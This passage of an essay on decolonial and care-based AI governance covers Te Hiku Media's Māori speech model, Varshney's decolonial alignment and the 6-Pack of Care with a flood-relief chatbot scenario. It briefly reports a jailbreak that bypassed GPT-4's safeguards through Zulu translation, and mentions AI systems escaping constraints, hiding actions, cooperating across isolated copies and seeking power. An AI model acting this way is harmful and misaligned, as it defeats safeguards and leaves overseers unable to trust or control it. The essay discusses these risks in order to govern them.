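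Outside developers can use the finished model through a service called Papa Reo. According to Kukutai (2024), anyone who wants access must sign a legally binding agreement. The licence forbids using the service for surveillance or tracking, for building collections of Māori text or speech, and for mining Māori data. Under Te Hiku Media's *Kaitiakitanga License* for its transcription website, people who upload a recording keep guardianship of it and decide whether Te Hiku may use it to improve the service.

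| Stage | Who can refuse | What they can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Each volunteer | To give their voice |
| Choosing training data | Te Hiku's language specialists | Inaccurate, offensive or restricted material |
| Releasing a model | Language specialists and engineers together | A version that fails local speakers |
| Giving access | Te Hiku | Developers who won't sign, and forbidden uses |
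| Reusing uploads | Whoever uploaded the recording | Its use to improve the service |

One of these refusals delayed a product, but refusal becomes less effective once a model has been trained. A volunteer can easily decline to record their voice, but deleting a recording after training doesn't remove what the model learned from it.

The evidence comes mostly from Te Hiku itself, and the data and the design improved together, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from careful selection. The community also exercises its authority through very few people. Two or three language specialists and three or four engineers reviewed each version on behalf of five tribes, and Leoni and colleagues describe no formal way for a tribe to overrule them. These reviewers are still much closer to the people affected than a company on another continent would be, and nine of the 11 people on the data science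 project were Indigenous.

*Māori text to speech model spurns Big Tech's values* (2026) describes a computer voice that another Māori researcher, Keegan, has decided not to release publicly. He is discussing guardianship with three tribes because he believes it "needs to sit with them" rather than with the university. A local company donated the hosting and computing power for only a year, so tribes that become guardians of a model will also have to find the money to run it.

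Te Hiku has had more secure support. Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* reports that a government ministry is funding Papa Reo for seven years, partly so that smaller Indigenous communities can build their own tools. Te Hiku's data sovereignty therefore depends on state money, although earlier governments suppressed the language.

### Proposals for AI design and global rules

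Te Hiku decides what its own model does, but most people use models that someone else has built. In *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2023), IBM researcher Kush Varshney argues that when the companies behind those models teach them how to behave, they repeat the colonial habit of moral absolutism, the assumption that one set of values is right for everyone. People can disagree about what "helpful" and "harmless" mean, starting with whom the model should help. By this reasoning, even the constitution that 1,000 Americans wrote for Anthropic's experimental model was flawed, because it was still one list for every user.

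Varshney sets four requirements:

- Developers of applications should be able to adjust a model to their users' values and local law.
- Those values should come from the communities that will use the model.
- People should be able to express values in other forms than commands, such as stories.
- The methods should be cheap enough for communities to afford.

Varshney finds a basis for this in Hindu thought, which distinguishes duties common to everyone from *viśeṣa-dharma*, the duties of a particular person in a particular situation. For example, a doctor can believe in telling the truth and still lie to a patient to prevent a dangerous shock. Work on decolonial AI more often draws on relational ethics, which starts from people's ties to one another, but he thinks this work has not yet challenged moral absolutism.

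The fourth requirement is partly a mathematical problem. Adjusting every number in a large model is expensive, so engineers often use low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original numbers alone and adds a small correction:

*new weights = old weights + B × A,*

where B is a tall, thin table of numbers and A is a short, wide one. If one layer of a model is a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, it contains about 16.8 million. With B at 4,096 by 8 and A at 8 by 4,096, a community would have to train only 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Varshney's example of what open models allow is UlizaLlama, which the organisation Jacaranda Health made for East Africa by training Meta's Llama 2 further on 322 million tokens (words or parts of words) of Swahili text.

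Some critics think Hindu philosophy is a bad basis for AI because of its association with caste. Varshney answers that people can separate the tradition from caste, and points out that it has always included fierce internal argument. He acknowledges that Hindu nationalists have used decolonial language to justify hostility to Muslims. This is a serious problem for his proposal, because an AI model that adopts a community's values may adopt the values of whoever dominates that community. Common duties such as avoiding harm provide a minimum standard, but his example of the doctor shows that context can override them.

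The proposal also conflicts with the case for restricting dangerous models, because the access that lets a clinic adapt a model to its patients also lets a criminal remove its safeguards. Varshney relied on others' argument that open models add negligible danger, and he saw rejecting paternalistic reasons for control as decolonial. It is much harder to assume the danger is negligible now that freely downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones. A company could offer customisation within fixed limits, but Varshney regards that as superficial because the company still sets the limits.

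Varshney's call for open models is also in tension with Te Hiku's practice of keeping its model behind a contract. The two positions are compatible if the rule depends on power, so that large companies open the models they built from everyone's data and small communities may keep control of their own. Open access for all would mostly benefit whoever has the most computers.

In *At the Tensions of South and North* (2022), Marie-Therese Png, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, identified three roles in global AI governance for people and institutions in the Global South. They can challenge arrangements that exclude them, supply expertise on how risks appear in their own societies, and offer other models of governance, such as cooperation among Southern countries.

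Expertise matters for extreme risks as well as everyday ones. In 2023, researchers at Brown University bypassed GPT-4's safeguards by translating harmful requests into languages such as Zulu. Zulu-speaking testers could have found this weakness, which a safety institute working only in English could easily have missed.

### What community control can't stop

A licence binds only the people who sign it. OpenAI trained its speech recogniser, Whisper, on a huge quantity of audio from the web, including Māori audio, and Te Hiku's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* lists an article that calls Whisper "another case study in Colonisation". A community can protect data by keeping it private, but a radio station can't do this with what it broadcasts. Permission to train on Māori data also wouldn't make a dangerous model any safer if a frontier developer lost control of it.

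Decolonial scholars can reply that nobody designed these licences to stop a runaway AI system, and that frontier developers depend on the rest of the world for more than data. They need workers to label examples, minerals for chips, and land, water and electricity for data centres. Communities that together withheld several of these would have some power, and Png's call for Southern solidarity suggests a similar strategy. But no such coalition has yet slowed a frontier developer, and a company that one country refuses can usually find another.

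Many governments in the Global South would rather invite AI companies in than keep them out. Mohamed and colleagues quote a prediction by the investor Kai-Fu Lee that developing countries will become economically dependent on whichever of China or the United States supplies their AI software. A minister who believes this has a strong reason to build up AI at home as quickly as possible. The same minister might see a treaty limiting frontier models as similar to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which five countries kept their nuclear weapons and the others promised not to acquire any.

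Decolonial writers answer that a government is not the same as the people it governs. The systems that worried Mohamed and colleagues included India's and Kenya's national identity schemes and a predictive policing system in Delhi, all run by governments of former colonies. Indigenous peoples in particular often need protection from their own states. This is a good answer, but it makes representation harder, because giving India a seat doesn't give one to the tribal groups within it. Opinion also differs among countries. In the seven-country survey, Brazilians slightly preferred firms to government.

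### A warning from Beijing

An extinction warning came from outside the West in November 2026, when Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026). The essay said that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival.

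The essay also complains about exclusion. It cites World Bank figures for the share held by a few developed countries: 87% of large models, 86% of AI start-ups and 91% of the industry's venture capital. It accuses unnamed countries of bypassing the UN, forming small clubs and using export controls to divide the industry. Its proposed remedies include computing power and training for developing countries, and early cooperation on less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief. Each state would choose how to regulate AI, within shared red lines and with AI always under human control.

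It is uncertain how much the essay reveals about Chinese policy. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, and it does not call for slowing down.

It makes fear of extinction hard to dismiss as a purely Western preoccupation. But its remedies differ from those in most Western warnings, since Qing Yuan proposes no licence for frontier models and no limit on training them.

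For decolonial critics, though, changing who issues the warning does not settle who counts as humanity. The essay attributes a single view of individual and public interests to developing countries in general and does not mention Indigenous peoples. Qiushi presents the World AI Cooperation Organization, established in Shanghai in 2026, as China's response to the Global South's appeals. But China is one of the two leading AI powers, and powerful states have often offered to speak for poorer ones in colonial history.

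Poorer countries can still use the rivalry between the United States and China to ask for computing power, seats on inspection teams or a say in where to set a limit on training, if both governments want their support. They have less leverage over enforcement, because most frontier models are trained in those two countries, where neither a Kenyan regulator nor a Māori licence has any authority.

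## Care-based proposals

Te Hiku's language specialists refused to release a speech model that misspelt words spoken in the local accent. They judged the model by how well it served particular people, regardless of its average score. Care ethics, which the psychologist Carol Gilligan and the philosopher Nel Noddings developed in the 1980s, makes this way of judging central to morality. It starts from dependence and relationships, and its test is whether anyone has noticed a particular person's needs and met them.

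The political scientist Joan Tronto applied care ethics to institutions. *The Deeply Political Act of Caring* (Tronto, 2016) describes four phases of care. If an elderly man has stopped eating, *caring about* him means noticing. *Caring for* him means accepting responsibility for helping, as a daughter or a social worker might. *Care-giving* is the work itself, such as cooking meals he can swallow, and it takes competence. *Care-receiving* means finding out how he responds. If he turns out to be lonely rather than ill, the process starts again. Elsewhere, Tronto adds a fifth phase, *caring with*, which concerns whether a society shares care justly or leaves the work to badly paid women and the benefits to people who can afford them. Different people often handle different phases, and a manager who sets the budget for home visits may never have met the man.

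Tronto also asks who gets to avoid this work. She uses the term "privileged irresponsibility" for powerful people's freedom to leave care to others without noticing. One excuse is the "protection pass", which soldiers and police claim when they say that protecting everyone exempts them from other kinds of care. Civic AI, a project that draws on Tronto's work, suggests that AI companies claim passes too, for example by pointing to their donations to safety research. A company could use its work to prevent extinction as an excuse for neglecting the people who label its data, even if the public worried about those workers as much as ever. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments didn't test this form of the distraction claim.

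### Needs and expected losses

The calculation about central control compared expected losses, meaning each harm multiplied by its probability. A benefits office could use the same method. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a benefit, and 1,000 of them have no written lease. Caseworkers wrongly reject 4% of each group, or 400 people in total. An AI system would wrongly reject 300, but 200 of them would have no lease. If every wrongful rejection counts equally, the AI is better. But it would raise the risk for people without a lease from 4% to 20%, while lowering it for everyone else to about 1%.

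An expected-loss calculation could give more weight to the harm done to people without leases. In this example, the caseworkers do better if a wrongful rejection hurts those people more than about 1.6 times as much as it hurts others. But somebody first has to discover that these people exist and how much a rejection harms them. Tronto (2010) argues in *Creating Caring Institutions* that any agency that treats needs as fixed will probably get them wrong and do harm. Care ethics and expected-loss calculations are compatible on this kind of question, because listening to claimants supplies numbers that the calculation requires.

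Care ethics and expected-value calculations are further apart on extinction. The calculations can give enormous weight to people who may live millions of years from now, but care depends on asking people what they need and seeing how they respond, which nobody can do with those people. Care ethics still gives a strong reason to prevent extinction, since everyone alive today depends on others for protection. It helps much less in deciding how much to spend on a 1% risk of catastrophe when a hospital needs the same money.

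The two approaches can also differ on what counts as success. Tang (2026) argues that a benevolent AI that made wise decisions for everyone would still be dangerous, because people would lose the ability to govern themselves, much as they would lose their strength if they sent robots to the gym in their place. A calculation that counted only health, wealth and survival would leave out that loss.

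### What the 6-Pack requires

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, and Caroline Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI turned Tronto's phases into the "6-Pack of Care", six principles for designing and governing AI systems. The first five follow her phases, and Tang and Green added the sixth to stop a useful system from becoming a permanent ruler. They call a system bounded in this way a *kami*, after the Shinto spirit of a particular river or grove. Tang describes the six principles as a minimum standard. The institute's *Civic AI* presents them as an addition to existing alignment approaches rather than a replacement.

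| Principle | What a developer or public body has to do | What outsiders would check |
|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | Seek out affected people, including quiet groups, and let them correct the record of what they said | Which affected groups are missing |
| Responsibility | Publish a contract with a named owner, limits, conditions for stopping and compensation | What share of promises have an owner with the necessary authority, and how many the owner keeps |
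| Competence | Test new rules on a small scale and record the reasons for every decision | What share of audited decisions follow the rules and leave a usable record |
| Responsiveness | Answer urgent appeals within 48 hours and let affected people help write tests | Whether people trust the system more or less after it has harmed them and tried to repair the harm |
| Solidarity | Let people take their records elsewhere, and share warnings with other organisations | Whether groups that usually disagree support the same decisions |
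| Symbiosis | Limit the system's purpose, computing power and lifespan, and rehearse handing over its work | Whether it could shut down on schedule without anyone losing a service or a right |

Civic AI proposes that each community set its own threshold for these measures. A system would only have to meet that threshold, because developers who chase ever higher scores tend to game them. An independent board of residents, lawyers and specialists could pause a system or veto major changes, and would have to publish its reasons. Governments could enforce much of the rest by refusing to buy systems whose records people can't move and by paying suppliers according to the promises they keep.

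Auditors could use documents to check most of the promises and decisions. The measure of trust is less reliable, because a warm apology might raise it even if the fault remained. Tronto made a similar point about customer surveys in hospitals and universities, where satisfying people may not be the same as caring for them well.

Boards, auditors and compensation funds also cost money. Civic AI replies that suppliers can include this cost in their prices, as builders do with the cost of a bond against bad work. It adds that small community projects could use shared insurance or an automatic pause instead.

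### A claim for flood relief

Civic AI's website describes an invented city that launches a chatbot after a flood to help residents claim emergency cash. Residents describe their needs in their own languages, by voice message, text or kiosk, and each gets a link showing how the city used their words. Elena, who works nights at a hospital, explains that the flood destroyed her lease and she can't prove where she lived. An assembly of residents recommends accepting several kinds of proof. The city agrees to accept a utility bill, an employer's letter or a neighbour's statement. It rejects a fourth option, bank statements, because requiring them might exclude people, and it has to publish that reason.

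A named official, the participation officer, is accountable for keeping a public list of promises, including a decision within 48 hours on any claim that affects someone's livelihood. Anyone whose claim the bot wrongly rejects receives compensation from money the city has set aside. Before a new rule takes effect, the bot runs it for a week without acting on it, then tries it on 10% of claims, and goes back to the old rule if more than 15% of those lead to appeals.

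The contract in Civic AI's story also requires a pause if "denials spike >25% in any district". In the district where many night-shift workers live, the bot denies 31% of claims in one day, including Elena's, which it rejects because she has no lease. The board pauses the bot, and the city drops the lease requirement and makes emergency payments that it can correct later.

Then speakers of one language complain that the bot has mistranslated the rules. In Civic AI's account of the repair, the city pays them to help write a test of the bot's translations, and the bot fails it. From then on, doubtful translations go to bilingual staff instead of causing automatic rejections. Elena gets a new decision and an explanation of what changed, and the city checks whether the people it failed now trust the system more. After six weeks the bot shuts down and the housing office takes over its records.

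Even in this hypothetical success story, the bot rejected Elena for having no lease after she had already told the city about hers. Attentiveness helps only if what people say reaches whoever writes the rules.

The trigger for the pause is also hard to specify. It could mean a rejection rate above 25% or a rise of 25% over the usual rate. Under the first reading, small districts will cause false alarms. In a district that receives 13 claims a day and normally rejects 15% of them, four rejections exceed the limit, and chance alone would produce at least four on about 12% of days. With 20 such districts, at least one would trigger a pause on more than 90% of days. A higher limit or a longer period would prevent most of these pauses but leave people like Elena waiting longer. Choosing a limit therefore still requires weighing expected losses, though under the 6-Pack claimants help decide how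 serious each kind of harm is.

### Relational ethics and ubuntu

The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane also starts from relationships, but emphasises power more. In *Algorithmic injustice* (2021), she argues that developers should begin with the people a system is most likely to harm, and should try to understand a pattern before using it to make predictions. If a model showed that people without leases were often rejected, Birhane would want to know why they lacked papers and whether the city should be sorting them this way. Tang and Green concentrate on controlling a system that somebody has already decided to use, whereas Birhane questions that decision, much as DAIR does when it says that not building is sometimes right.

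Sabelo Mhlambi's *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020) applies ubuntu to AI. Ubuntu is a southern African philosophy often summed up as "a person is a person through other persons". Mhlambi argues that Western thought has made rationality the mark of a person, which helped justify excluding people whom the powerful considered less rational. He argues that AI built on the same idea can repeat this exclusion. He also objects to companies turning personal data into a commodity and concentrating power over it.

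The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* notes the theory's affinities with African ethics, but care ethics usually describes someone with a need and someone who meets it. In ubuntu, relationships make both of them persons, so Elena's wrongful rejection also damages the community that rejected her, and compensating her would repair only part of the harm. Ubuntu may be more open to abuse by a community that demands conformity, because the community helps make someone a person. Care ethicists face a related criticism, that praising care can encourage women to sacrifice themselves.

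### What anyone has tried

Nobody appears to have published a trial or evaluation of all six principles together. In March 2026, Tang asked an Oxford audience to choose one public service, let citizens help design its AI, and publish the failures as well as the successes. The request suggests that such trials had not happened yet.

The main example is Taiwan's 2024 assembly on scam advertisements. Tang says that advertisements impersonating real people fell by 94% within a year, but Taiwan's new anti-fraud law may explain most of the fall. The 6-Pack also grew out of that assembly, so the assembly is not an independent test of it. In another of the project's examples, on long-term care, the people closest to the problem helped define responsible AI, but this did not produce a working system.

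The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI Conference* describes several tools shown at the March event, including a watch that alerts carers to a possible seizure, and concludes that there is no technological barrier to civic AI. The tools show that individual parts of civic AI can work, but not that a board would pause a popular service or that a city would pay compensation on time.

Civic AI's *Community Voices on AI* (2026) reports a small opinion exercise from the conference. Of those who voted on each statement, 93% thought people should know when AI helps decide their benefits, housing or health care, and 97% wanted to be able to reach a real person in any government service. Although the event promoted local systems, 74% wanted Britain to create an independent body with the power to shut down harmful AI. But the 61 participants had chosen to attend, and each statement received only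 about 28 votes on average.

### Partial and paternal care

Tronto identified two dangers in care, parochialism and paternalism. Parochial carers favour people close to them. Noddings at first argued that people owe less to distant strangers who can't respond to their care, and critics replied that this excused the rich from thinking about the poor. She later accepted stronger duties to strangers. Fiona Robinson and others have extended care ethics to relations among countries.

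Tang and Green treat parochialism as a possible safety feature, since a system that looks after one river has no mandate to manage the forest. This limits what the system does but doesn't help people who live outside its area. Civic AI itself reports that, according to a Reuters investigation, Meta rerouted scam advertisements to nearby places without similar rules after Taiwan passed its law. Japan then began preparing its own law, which the project presents as encouraging, but until other countries adopt similar rules, protecting people in one place can move the harm to their neighbours.

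Paternalistic carers assume they know best, and Tang acknowledges that colonial rulers also spoke of care. One of Tronto's warning signs is an institution that excludes the people it serves because they lack expertise. Critics fear the same exclusion from a small body of experts protecting humanity from AI. Tronto proposes giving every institution a place where people can argue about what they need, and flattening its hierarchy. Tang and Green add appeals and the freedom to leave, but nobody can leave the reach of a frontier model that might cause a global disaster.

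The recipient's opinion is also an imperfect test of care. Pip Seton Bennett of University College London disputes the claim, found in Tronto's work, that an action counts as caring only if the recipient recognises it as care. This matters for extreme risks because people saved from a disaster that never happens may notice only the burdens of the precautions. If Bennett is right, preventing the disaster can still be care. But an agency could use the same argument to dismiss everyone who objects to its methods.

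### When the danger is fast and global

Care takes time, and there might be none if an AI system escaped its developer's control. Civic AI answers that people can set limits slowly and let machines act quickly within them. Citizens would decide in advance what must trigger a pause, and software would impose the pause at once. This works for dangers that people can foresee and measure, such as a jump in rejected claims, but it is less reassuring when a system hides what it is doing.

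Tang and Green also argue that many local systems are safer than one powerful one, because no single failure can bring them all down. Their technical essay, Civic AI's *Inside the Kami*, draws support from recent work by Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who disagree about how dangerous AI is but have both pointed towards more limited, specialised systems. Tang and Green concede that engineering can't settle who has a right to decide.

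The safety of having many AI systems depends on the systems being different from one another. A thousand towns might run the same downloadable model under different names, and one flaw would then affect them all. Civic AI warns that badly secured local agents could become "a decentralized botnet waiting to be recruited". The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed how easily copies that were supposed to be isolated can cooperate. Tang and Green also accept that a system can seek power within its assigned task, so they want outside checks on its limits rather than relying on its own reports.

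None of this stops a company from building an unlimited system elsewhere. The project calls its approach partial protection against that and offers no guarantee. In a forum discussion, *Plurality and 6pack care*, Tang described the approach as a complement to work on the dangers of misaligned AI. People who want a treaty or a licensing agency could accept the 6-Pack as a partial, complementary measure.

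Advocates of centralised governance could apply parts of the care-based approach to the authority they propose. An agency with power over frontier models could publish the conditions under which it would halt a training run, name the official who answers for the decision, and compensate a company whose run it halted by mistake. Its powers could expire unless legislators renewed them.
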